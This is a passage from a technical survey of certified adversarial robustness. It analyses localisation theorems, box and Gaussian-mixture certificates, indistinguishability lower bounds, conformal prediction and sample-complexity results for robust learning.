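The robust risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class k has a robust risk of at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k, and let A⁻ be the set of points whose whole ball of radius r lies inside A. An example of class k in A⁻ is correctly classified and cannot be attacked. An example of class k outside A⁻ is misclassified or attackable, unless it lies so close to the edge of the unit ball that the only moves out of A also leave the domain. Pal and colleagues rule out this exception by assuming that all data lie at least 0.1 from the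 edge and that r is at most 0.1. Therefore, A⁻ contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of class k.

It remains to bound the volume of A⁻. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality concerns the set E + F, which contains every sum of a point in E and a point in F:

Vol(E + F)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/d) + Vol(F)^(1/d).

Take E to be A⁻ and F to be a ball of radius r. A step of length r from a point in A⁻ never leaves A, so E + F fits inside A. The volume of F is r^d times that of the unit ball, and so at least r^d times that of A. The inequality becomes

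Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/d) + r·Vol(A)^(1/d),

which rearranges to Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − r)^d·Vol(A). Since 1 − r is at most exp(−r), the class is localised. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.1, the safe examples of class k lie in about 3 parts in 10¹⁴¹ of the region that the classifier gives to the class.

### How little the condition excludes

That fraction is less restrictive than it looks, because a ball of radius 0.9 has exactly the same share of the unit ball's volume. A class spread uniformly over the smaller ball is therefore localised for r = 0.1, with δ = 0 and C equal to the volume of the unit ball. The premise puts all data inside that smaller ball, so every class is localised regardless of the classifier. If two classes were both uniform on the smaller ball and a coin toss decided each label, both would satisfy the condition, but no classifier could achieve more than 50% accuracy on them.

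The theorem is false without the premise. Suppose 95% of the inputs are dogs, spread uniformly over the unit ball. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of 5%, but any set that contains 95% of the dogs takes up at least 95% of the ball.

The theorem's remaining content is in the constant C. The regions that a classifier assigns to K classes cannot overlap, so the smallest region has at most 1/K of the unit ball's volume. If the classes are equally common, the class with that region must put 1 − Kδ of its probability on a set at most 1/K as large as the ball of radius 1 − r. For the coin-toss data, this proves that the robust risk is at least 25%, while the true value is 50%. The theorem thus adds a factor of K to what the premise already implies, and for the class with the largest region it may add nothing.

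C is informative only if the region is exponentially small. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9998 has half the volume of the unit ball. C must also be interpreted relative to the volume of the unit ball, which is about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶ in that dimension. If C were 1, every distribution on the unit ball would count as localised.

Pal and colleagues take the theorem as a sign that natural images are localised, since people classify them robustly. The images may well be localised, but under the theorem's premise the same conclusion would follow even if people were guessing.

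### Separation is what makes a robust classifier possible

Pal and colleagues point out that localisation is not sufficient either, because all the classes may share the same small set. This worry is realistic, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that at higher resolution, image datasets with all classes pooled become more localised and attacks become easier.

Their remedy is strong localisation. Each class k again has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2r of the other classes' sets. If both conditions hold, there is a classifier with robust risk at most δ + γ.

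The classifier predicts class k at every point that is within r of S_k and not within r of any other class's set. Its predictions elsewhere can be arbitrary. If an example of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2r from the other sets, then after a move of length at most r it is within r of S_k and more than r from the others, so the prediction is still k. The argument fails only for examples outside S_k, which make up at most δ of the class, and for those within 2r of another set, which make up at most γ.

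This proof does not use the volume of S_k. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had already proved the case δ = γ = 0 with no condition on volume. If the classes are at least 2r apart, assigning every input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change shorter than r, because such a change leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

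Separated classes can also fill most of the input space. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and one class contains every image whose first pixel is below 0.4, while the other contains every image whose first pixel is above 0.6. Together they fill 80% of the cube of possible images, whatever its dimension. A classifier that thresholds the first pixel at 0.5 labels every image in both classes correctly, even after any change with ℓ2 norm less than 0.1.

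For ℓ2 attacks, a distance of r between one class and another's set is not enough to guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Suppose two equally common classes each sit at a single point, and the points are 1.5r apart. The attacker can move either point to the midpoint, where any label is wrong for at least one class, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 50%. Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might reduce the required distance from 2r to r, but this example rules that out for ℓ2 attacks.

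The allowance γ lets classes overlap a little. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the inputs lie in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. One class lies in a very thin slab where the first coordinate is almost 0, and the other in a slab where the second is almost 0. The slabs cross, but only examples near the crossing are vulnerable. A fraction of about 2r of each class lies within 2r of the other slab, so at r = 0.05 some classifier has a robust risk of about 10%, again in any dimension.

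### A small cap on the sphere

Pal and colleagues use another example to show how such data avoid the sphere theorem. Class 1 lies within 0.1 radians of a fixed point P on the unit sphere. Its density is proportional to 1/sin^(d−2)(θ), where θ is the angle from P. The size of the set of points at angle θ is proportional to sin^(d−2)(θ), so the two factors cancel and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

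The density of class 1 is unbounded near P, so the factor V in the sphere theorem is infinite and the bound for class 1 is vacuous. The theorem does not cover class 2, because the classifier assigns that label to more than half of the sphere.

The proposed classifier is a half-space that separates the two labels with a flat cut along the edge of the cap. An attacker with budget r can push a class 1 example across the cut if its angle exceeds 0.1 − r, which is true of a share r/0.1 of the class. In high dimension, almost no class 2 examples lie near the cap, so the robust risk is about 5r, or 5% at r = 0.01. At r = 0.1, the attacker can push all of class 1 across the cut, and the robust risk is 50%, no better than always predicting the same label.

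A different half-space does much better. Nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, 1.57 radians from P, which leaves plenty of room to move the cut outwards. With the cut at 0.8 radians, an attacker with r = 0.5 cannot push any example of class 1 across it. For d = 3,072, the same attacker succeeds on fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ examples of class 2.

Class 2 covers practically the whole sphere, so it is not localised in any useful sense. The theorem for the unit ball would require both of these equally common classes to be localised, but that requirement comes from the ball's edge, which a sphere doesn't have. A region that covers much more than half of the sphere can shrink by 0.5 radians and lose almost none of its area.

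### Certificates for data near a few subspaces

These proofs show only that a robust classifier exists. A practical certificate needs sets with a simple description, because nobody can compute the distance from a photograph to the set of all possible photographs of dogs. Pal and colleagues use linear subspaces, which are flat sheets through the origin, and assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional subspace.

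The classifier rebuilds an input as a weighted sum of training examples. It looks for weights that keep both the reconstruction error and the sum of the weights' absolute values small, which favours solutions with few examples. If the assumption holds, most of the chosen examples should come from the input's class, so the classifier takes a majority vote of their labels.

The certificate comes from an equivalent form of the same problem, which is to multiply the input by a constant and find the nearest point of a certain polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each training example contributes two opposite constraints to the polytope, and the voters are the examples with a constraint that holds with equality at the nearest point. Inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face have the same voters and so the same label. These inputs form a polyhedron that extends without limit in some directions,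 so the certificate covers some very large changes to the input. In other directions, a small change may take the input outside the polyhedron.

On MNIST, with images scaled to length 1 and 10,000 training images, the subspace classifier was right about 97% of the time. Randomized smoothing's certified accuracy fell below chance at r ≈ 0.06. Attacks confined to the polyhedra brought the smoothed classifier's accuracy below chance at about r = 0.4. By construction, these attacks did not change the subspace classifier's answers.

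This comparison shows that the two methods protect against different changes, not that one is better. The smoothing certificates used only 100 noise samples per image for the final estimate, which limits any certified radius to about 1.5 times the noise level. Attacks that were allowed to leave the polyhedra fooled the subspace classifier. Pal and colleagues derive an exact ℓ2 radius for this classifier, but computing it requires solving an optimisation problem with too many constraints to be practical.

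If the classes follow subspaces only roughly, the polyhedra remain valid because they depend only on the geometry of the projection. But accuracy falls because the vote includes examples from several classes, and the certificate may cover a wrong prediction. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features that another network computes from the image, so the polyhedra cover changes to the features. It remains open whether a tiny change to the image can cause a large change in the features.

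### Changing a few pixels by any amount

In their 2024 paper, Pal and colleagues consider attackers who may change up to r pixel values, each to any value between 0 and 1. One such change can take an image to the edge of the cube, so they can't use the earlier premise and rely instead on an inequality due to Michel Talagrand. If a set B fills a share Vol(B) of the cube, then the points that differ from every member of B in at least r coordinates fill a share of at most exp(−r²/d)/Vol(B).

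Take B to be everything that the classifier does not label k. The safe examples of class k then lie in a set of volume at most

exp(−r²/d) / (1 − Vol(A)),

where A is the region with label k. The cube has volume 1, so this condition does exclude something. For images of 28 × 28 pixels and a class with a tenth of the cube, withstanding 100 changed pixels requires the class to fit almost entirely into about 3 parts in a million of the cube. A uniform class cannot do that. For 13 changed pixels the limit is 90% of the cube, which is hardly a restriction.

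Confining the data to a small volume does not guarantee robustness to changed pixels either. If the data are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube of side a, they become more localised as a shrinks, but the bound on their concentration function, 2·exp(−t²/d) for t changed pixels, stays the same. The number of changed pixels does not depend on the scale of the data, so a classifier that splits the cube in half is just as fragile when the cube is tiny.

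The accompanying classifier, Box-NN, represents each class with boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1, so it reduces the gap between the distance to the nearest box and the distance to the nearest box with a different label by at most 2. The prediction therefore stays the same if the number of changed pixels is less than half the original gap.

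The usual score for such methods is the median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. On MNIST, Box-NN reached 13, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, it reached 22, compared with 16 for a method that blanks out random pixels and takes a vote. Box-NN's certificates are exact, while the voting method's have a 5% chance of error.

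These certificates also stay valid when the boxes fit the data poorly, but the leads shrink and accuracy falls. At small attack sizes, some older methods already certified more images than Box-NN. Pal and colleagues also report that boxes are harder to fit to more complicated datasets.

### Gaussian classes in a pretrained network's features

Photographs do not fit into a few boxes or subspaces, but a trained network may map them to features with a simpler shape. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to make each class Gaussian in the feature space, so that its natural set S_k is an ellipsoid. One can then calculate strong localisation from the means and covariances.

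Ellipsoids can still be a bad choice of sets. For example, two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions might have standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 8 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the means classifies all but 0.13% of examples correctly under attacks with r = 1. A ball around one mean needs a radius of about 57 to hold 99% of its class, but that ball also contains about 93% of the other class. With these sets, the test for strong localisation fails completely, even though a linear classifier is robust on almost all the data.

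Emmanouilidis and colleagues therefore derive their certificate from the classifier itself. It gives each class a score based on the squared distance from the class's mean, measured in units of the class's spread, with adjustments for the size of the ellipsoid and the frequency of the class. Write M for the lead of the best score over the second best. A move of length t in feature space reduces the lead over any other class by at most 2ct + λt², where c bounds the slope of the score differences and λ bounds their downward curvature. The prediction is therefore safe up to

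t = M / (c + √(c² + λM)).

If all classes have the same covariance, λ is 0 and the formula becomes M/(2c). With two classes, this is exactly the distance from a point to a flat boundary.

Attackers change images, not features, so the last step is to divide t by a local Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change near that image. The experiments start from FARE-4, an attack-resistant version of an image network trained to match pictures with captions. Emmanouilidis and colleagues add layers that reduce its output to 128 features and train them to make the classes more Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 the classifier was right on 90.1% of clean images, with these certified accuracies:

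| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian-mixture classifier | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet it reached 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. The strongest competitor, which cleans up noisy images with a diffusion model, reached 67.0% and 42.2% but took 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 minutes.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that when features are only approximately Gaussian, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2), where κ is the relative entropy between the true features and the fitted mixture. If κ is 0.02, the loss is at most 10 percentage points, but at κ = 2 the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping κ small is hard in 128 dimensions, where an error of 0.18 standard deviations in each fitted mean raises κ to 2 for a single Gaussian class with independent features. The proof also compares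 only how often the two distributions produce certified points, not whether the labels are right, so a bound on accuracy in the usual sense would need the labels to match as well.

An auditor with fresh labelled images does not need this theorem. The formula for t follows from algebra on the scores and holds for any distribution of the features, so the auditor can count the images that are both correctly classified and certified. The audit does depend on L, which is a more serious problem for the published figures because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, a statistical method that does not guarantee an upper bound. If the true constant is twice the estimate, the safe radius is half the certified radius. The percentages in the table are therefore estimates of certified accuracy, and guaranteeing them would require a proven upper bound on L.

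### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of the data to decide which changes a certificate should cover. For each input, the method finds the 500 nearest training examples, measures how they vary, and applies randomized smoothing with noise shaped to match that variation. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions where the neighbours differ more.

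They tested the method on 100 photographs of celebrities, with a network that detects smiles. Its certified accuracy was 92% at noise levels 0.1 and 0.5, compared with 72% and 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the same noise level produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. Ordinary smoothing adds noise of that size to every pixel value, while the new method multiplies the variation among the neighbours by it, so the two certificates cover regions of different shape and size.

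The ellipsoid spans at most 500 directions, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a photograph. It has no thickness in the remaining directions, so the certificate does not cover even a tiny change that leaves the span, and it does not cover an attacker who can alter pixels freely. If the neighbours represent the natural variation badly, the calculation is still correct for the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid does not match the changes that occur naturally.

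Even when the neighbours are a good guide, the guarantee applies only with the noise fixed at the shape computed for the original input. A system that receives an altered image would compute a new shape from that image's own neighbours, which amounts to using a slightly different classifier. The certificate does not rule out a different answer from this second classifier.

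## Proofs by indistinguishability: what a finite sample cannot reveal about labels near the data

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, a robust classifier always exists, because the true rule has zero robust risk on any data. A learner still has to find that rule, or one that matches it throughout the perturbation sets. Its sample contains labels only for naturally occurring inputs, but an attacker can move an input to a place where these never occur.

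We can prove that a learning task is impossible by describing two worlds that produce the same sample but have different correct answers. The learner's output depends only on the sample, so it is the same in both worlds and wrong in at least one. Adding computing power or randomizing the algorithm does not help. In some proofs the two samples are only very likely to be the same, which makes the lower bound on the learner's failure slightly smaller.

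### Two bits that always agree

Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with strings of d bits. The first two bits always agree, and the others are fair coin tosses. The true rule copies either the first bit or the second, and learning theorists call a rule that copies a single bit a dictator.

Whether the true rule copies the first bit or the second, every example in the sample either starts with 11 and has label 1 or starts with 00 and has label 0. Ordinary learning is trivial here, since both rules have zero error. But an attacker who may flip one bit can change a string that starts with 11 into one that starts with 01, which has label 0 under the first rule and label 1 under the second. Whichever label a classifier gives this string is wrong under one of the two rules.

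Write R(h, c) for the exact-in-the-ball risk of classifier h when c is the true rule. For any two rules c₁ and c₂ and any classifier h,

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

This is a triangle inequality. If c₁ and c₂ disagree at a point the attacker can reach, h must disagree with one of them there. Every input is one flip away from a point where the two dictators disagree, so the left-hand side is 1 and h has a robust risk of at least 1/2 under one of the rules. This argument doesn't depend on the sample size, so more examples cannot lower the bound.

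More redundancy makes the problem worse. Suppose k bits always agree and the true rule copies one of them. Around each input, a classifier can match at most one of the k candidate rules, so its robust risk, averaged over the candidates, is at least 1 − 1/k. With 11 copies that is 91%. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, however, redundancy helps, because a majority vote over 11 copies withstands any five flips. The impossibility therefore depends on allowing a single flipped bit to change the true label. If the true label never changes within a perturbation set, each example's label also determines the labels around it, and this obstacle disappears.

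### Only trivial classes survive every distribution

Gourdeau and colleagues extend the example to every class of rules on bit strings. They call a class efficiently robustly learnable if the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially with d, 1/ε and 1/δ. They call a class trivial if it contains at most two rules and these disagree on every input, so one example identifies the true rule. They prove that, under the exact-in-the-ball definition, only trivial classes are efficiently robustly learnable for every distribution against an attacker who can flip even one bit.

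A non-trivial class contains two rules that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second by flipping one bit at a time, at some step the rules go from agreeing to disagreeing. So there is a string z on which they agree and a string one flip away on which they disagree. We then choose a distribution in which each bit that matters to the two rules differs from z with a tiny probability η, independently of the others, so that a draw almost always matches z on those bits.

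With 100 relevant bits and η equal to one in a billion, a sample of a million examples matches z in all of those bits with probability 90%. When it does, the sample fits both rules equally well, but the attacker can expose the difference between them on almost every input. By the triangle inequality, any learner has an expected robust risk of at least 45% under one of the rules.

Every string has positive probability under this distribution, so the attacker's strings are rare but possible, and a large enough sample would distinguish the rules. The theorem shows only that polynomially many examples are not enough, whereas no sample of any size distinguishes the two dictators.

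Gourdeau describes the distribution behind the theorem as badly behaved and quite unnatural. A guarantee for all distributions must cover this one too, but the theorem does not establish what happens on more ordinary data.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

One way to exclude such cases is to assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities. A distribution on bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit never changes a string's probability by more than a factor of α. The uniform distribution satisfies this with α = 1. Independent bits also qualify if each is 1 with a probability between 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α). A distribution in which two bits always agree does not qualify for any α, because flipping one of them reduces the string's probability to zero.

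This is nearly the opposite of what helps under the constant-in-the-ball definition, where a robust classifier benefits from empty space between the classes. A log-Lipschitz distribution helps here because it has no empty space, where the labels would remain unknown.

The assumption is restrictive for images. It implies that each of a bit's two values has probability at least 1/(1+α), whatever the values of all the other bits. If the surrounding pixels of a black-and-white image predict a pixel with 99.9% certainty, α must be at least 999.

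Gourdeau and colleagues test the assumption on monotone conjunctions, rules of the form "these k bits are all 1". The standard learner starts with a conjunction of all d bits and drops every bit that is 0 in an example labelled "yes". They prove that, for any fixed α, this learner needs only polynomially many examples against an attacker who can flip at most a constant multiple of log d bits. The proof treats short and long conjunctions separately.

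If the conjunction is short, examples labelled "yes" are common enough for the learner to recover the rule exactly, which makes its robust risk zero against any attacker. With confidence 1 − δ, it needs at most

m = (1+α)^(k+1) · ln(d/δ)

examples, rounded up. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and 95% confidence, that is about 20,300 under the uniform distribution. With α = 999 the formula gives about 10³⁴, so the theorem offers little comfort for strongly dependent pixels.

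If the conjunction is long, the learner may never see an example labeled "yes", but an attacker can rarely create one. Under the uniform distribution, fewer than one string in 10¹⁶ is within ten flips of satisfying a conjunction of 100 bits. The learner never drops a bit that belongs to the true conjunction, so it answers "no" wherever the true rule does. It can therefore err only on inputs the true rule labels "yes", which the attacker can rarely reach, so its robust risk is negligible.

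### Beyond log d flips

A stronger attacker can reach the "yes" region of conjunctions so long that the learner has probably never seen a string that satisfies them. If strings are uniformly random and two conjunctions have 40 bits each, with none in common, a string satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. Both conjunctions then label all of a billion examples "no" with probability 99.8%.

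Now suppose the attacker can flip 20 bits. More than half of all strings have at least 20 of a given conjunction's 40 bits set to 1, and in those strings the attacker can set the rest to 1, satisfying that conjunction without satisfying the other. A learner cannot tell from the sample which conjunction determines the labels, so its expected robust risk is at least about 25% for one of them. Always answering "no" would have an ordinary error of less than one in a trillion.

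Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) use this construction in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* to prove that robustly learning monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution takes at least 2^(κr) examples, for any constant κ below 2 and large enough d. At r = log₂ d this is nearly d², whereas ordinary learning needs a number proportional to d. Once r grows faster than log d, no polynomial number of examples is enough. The bound also applies to every class that includes the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

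The attacker here is much weaker than in the geometric theorems for bit strings. For d = 10,000, log₂ d is about 13, while the attacker in those theorems needs 117 flips. However, the geometric theorems apply to any imperfect classifier, whereas this result concerns what a learner can find out from its sample.

Some classes can be learned robustly without exponentially many samples. Under the uniform distribution, two different parity rules disagree on half of all strings, so a learner that outputs a reasonably accurate parity rule must have found the correct one. Gourdeau and colleagues show that parities can be learned efficiently and robustly under all log-Lipschitz distributions.

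They also extend the positive result from conjunctions to decision lists. A decision list is an ordered list of tests, and the first test an input passes determines its label. In a k-decision list, each test is a conjunction of at most k conditions, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0". Their 2021 paper covers k = 1 and k = 2, and also lists with any fixed k whose conditions all require a bit to be 1. Their 2022 paper covers all k-decision lists for fixed k, against an attacker who can flip up to log d bits.

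The proof for decision lists shows that a small enough error region has a small neighbourhood, whereas the geometric impossibility results used isoperimetry to show that every error region has a large one. This holds because the learned list and the true list disagree on a union of sets with simple logical descriptions, and such sets have small neighbourhoods when they are small enough themselves. An ordinary learner that reaches a small enough error is therefore also robust.

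"Sufficiently tiny" can mean extremely small. The resulting bound on the number of examples is polynomial in 1/ε, with degree of order 8^k·(1+α)^(2k²). Even for k = 2 and the uniform distribution, that expression is 16,384. The result establishes polynomial growth but gives no reason to expect that a practical number of examples would be enough. Gourdeau and colleagues left open whether every learner that needs polynomially many examples for ordinary accuracy is also robust to log d flips under the uniform distribution.

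### Asking for the missing labels

In these examples, a learner needs no assumption about the distribution if it can make membership queries, which ask for the label of any string it chooses. One query on a string that starts with 01 distinguishes the two dictators. For a monotone conjunction, the learner queries each string that has a single 0 and 1s everywhere else. The label is "no" exactly when the bit set to 0 belongs to the rule, so d queries identify the rule exactly, and the learned rule is then robust to any number of flips.

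For queries to help, the learner must be able to ask about the right points. Gourdeau's thesis considers learners that may ask only about points near their training examples. Under the uniform distribution, the number of examples or queries they need to learn conjunctions robustly still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget. A typical string has 0s in about half the positions where a long conjunction requires 1s, and the learner does not know which of the string's many 0s to change.

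A more powerful source of information is an oracle that checks whether the learner's classifier agrees with the true rule throughout a region around a training example, and returns a point of disagreement if there is one. If the region's radius is smaller than r, there are still many classes for which no learner succeeds on every distribution. If the radius equals r, such learning becomes possible, and the number of queries depends on the class. For photographs, someone would have to know the correct label of every permitted alteration of an image and find one that the classifier gets wrong, if one exists.

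### Bahadur and Savage on the mean

Statisticians knew this kind of argument long before adversarial examples. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, applied it to the mean of an unknown distribution. Suppose all 1,000 numbers in a sample lie between 0 and 1. The source may produce only numbers in that range, or it may also produce one billion with a probability of one in a million. A sample of this size would miss that value 99.9% of the time, but the value raises the mean by about 1,000.

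The same trick can move the mean of any distribution to any value with an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) recounts two consequences. If a test rejects the hypothesis "the mean is zero" at most 5% of the time under every distribution for which the hypothesis is true, it also rejects it at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false. And if a procedure always reports a bounded confidence interval, then for some distributions the interval misses the mean with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Assuming finite variance does not help, because the altered distribution also has finite variance.

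*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that the theorem does not apply when the values have a known, finite range, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid confidence interval. If all values lie between 0 and 1, an outcome with probability one in a million can change the mean by at most one millionth. Weaker assumptions can also be enough. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals for unbounded data by restricting the distribution's moments, which limits how much extreme values can affect the mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that the values are not negative. If such a quantity has a mean of at most 1, it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so observing 20 is evidence that the mean is above 1.

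### Label probabilities

Knowing the range does not help with a quantity that never appears in the sample. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies labels that are 0 or 1 but that the input does not fully determine. The aim is an interval for the probability that a new input has label 1. For every distribution, the interval must contain this probability at least 90% of the time, averaged over samples and new inputs.

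Suppose that every label is a fair coin toss, so the correct probability is 1/2 everywhere. In an alternative world, all inputs come from a list of a billion drawn in advance, and a single coin toss has permanently fixed the label of each. A sample of 1,000 examples contains a repeated input with a probability of at most about 0.1%, and without a repeat nobody can tell the two worlds apart. But in the alternative world the correct probability at each input is either 0 or 1. A valid interval therefore has to reach 0 and 1 even when every label is a fair coin toss.

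Barber shows that the expected length of a 90% interval is then at least 0.9, whatever the sample size. A procedure that ignores the data achieves the same expected length by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and an empty interval otherwise. If every input has label 1 with probability 0.01, the bound falls to 0.05, so short intervals are possible only where the labels are nearly certain.

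The theorem requires that no single input has positive probability, because an auditor could count the labels of inputs that keep recurring. Assuming that the label probability changes smoothly with the input also avoids the impossibility, but this helps little in high dimension. The estimation error of nearest-neighbour methods then shrinks like m^(−1/(d+2)) for m examples in d dimensions, so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that factor has 926 digits. If the images lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the rate can depend on that dimension instead, which reduces the factor to 4,096.

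### Correctness at one given input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their own age, history and symptoms. Earlier work had shown that, without assumptions about the distribution, ranges with this guarantee must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero.

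The two-worlds argument gives a similar limit when labels come from a finite list. Suppose a procedure takes a sample and an input x, and sometimes certifies that x has label y. We require that, for every distribution and every input, it issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time. In the first world, y is the correct label at x. The second world is the same except that the label is changed throughout a tiny region around x with total probability q. A sample of m examples misses this region with probability at least 1 − mq, and when it does, the procedure behaves the same way in both worlds. Since the procedure can certify y at most 5% of the time in the second world, where y is wrong, it can certify y at most 5% + mq of the time in the first.

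If x has probability zero, the region can be made small enough that mq is negligible. The procedure therefore certifies a correct label at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the sample and certifying at random 5% of the time. A certificate of correctness needs an assumption that rules out the second world, such as that the true rule belongs to a known class. Per-input certificates of stability are unaffected, because they depend only on the classifier, which is the same in both worlds.

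Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, which must hold on average within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. This is almost as demanding. For 95% coverage in all such groups, no method does substantially better than one designed for 99.5% coverage overall, which generally requires much wider ranges.

Restricting the groups helps, and the VC dimension of the collection of groups determines how much. For balls of similar inputs, the VC dimension is d + 1. Barber and colleagues prove that, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, the negative result holds again when the VC dimension is 2m + 2 or more. With d = 3,072, that rules out useful guarantees for all balls from 1,535 or fewer examples. Their positive result requires the VC dimension to be small compared with m/log² m times the minimum group size, which implies many millions of examples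 for these balls and a minimum group size of a tenth. Even then, a guarantee for a ball is an average over the natural inputs inside it, while an attacker can choose the worst point.

### Which averages a sample can guarantee

Averaging over inputs removes the problem of the tiny region, since mistakes there can change the average by at most q. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee of this average kind for any predictive model. The method fits the model on part of the sample and uses the rest to score how poorly each observed label agrees with the model's prediction. With 99 such scores and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For a new input, it reports every label whose score is at most the threshold. The new example's score is equally likely to have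 any rank among the 100, so the reported set contains the true label with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the model is very poor and the sample small, but the new example must come from the same source as the others.

An average is not enough by itself, though. The exact-in-the-ball risk is also an average over inputs, and so is the coverage in Barber's theorem. The difference lies in what an auditor can compute from each example:

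| Quantity averaged over inputs | Computable from each labelled example? | Known range? | Useful bound for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-in-the-ball error, with an exact verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a prediction set contains the label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact-in-the-ball error | No | Yes | No |
| Whether an interval contains the label probability | No | Yes | Only for very wide intervals, unless labels are nearly certain |
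| A measurement with no limit on its size | Yes | No | No |

The dictator functions show that examples alone cannot determine the exact-in-the-ball error, even for a trained classifier. If the classifier copies the first bit, its robust risk is 0 when the true rule also copies the first bit and 1 when the true rule copies the second, but the auditor sees the same examples in both cases.

An auditor can also bound the average error on stable inputs. Suppose the classifier and the verifier are fixed in advance, and 10,000 fresh examples are found to be stable within radius r. If the classifier mislabels 200 of them, then by Hoeffding's inequality its error rate on stable inputs is at most 3.4%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any distribution, but it does not identify which stable inputs the classifier mislabels.

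## How much data and computation robust learning needs

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the obstacle was that the learner had to guess the labels near the data. It doesn't have to guess them if each example's label holds throughout its perturbation set, but it can still fail because it has too few examples or too little computing time.

### One example or several in a Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The positive class is centred at a hidden vector θ and the negative class at −θ. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. Each example is its class's centre plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

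The noise in one coordinate can be much larger than the signal, but a learner can combine all d coordinates. It takes a single example, reverses its sign if the label is negative, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, this classifier has ordinary error of at most 1%.

If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to a constant r ≤ 1/4, the same method works when the learner averages on the order of r²√d examples. No learner can succeed with many fewer, because with fewer than on the order of r²√d/log d examples, any learner's expected robust risk is close to 50%, the risk of always giving the same answer. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

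The lower bound comes from the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ. If θ is drawn at random with standard normal coordinates, the learner can compute a best guess g from the training examples. Given those examples and the remaining uncertainty about θ, new positive examples scatter around g and new negative ones around −g, with the same spread. If no coordinate of g is larger than r in absolute value, the attacker can subtract g from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time. A coordinate of g has a typical size of √(m/(σ² + m)), which is small when there are few examples. More data makes g larger, until the attacker can no longer cancel it.

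The factor of 55 describes how the requirement grows with dimension and ignores constants. With d = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, the averaging learner trained on one example has an ordinary error of about 1% but a robust risk of about 48% at r = 0.25. With five examples, its robust risk falls to about 0.5%. The lower bound is also weak at this dimension. With one example, the largest coordinate of g is typically about 0.75, so the attack in the proof needs r to be roughly 0.75.

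The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robust accuracy.

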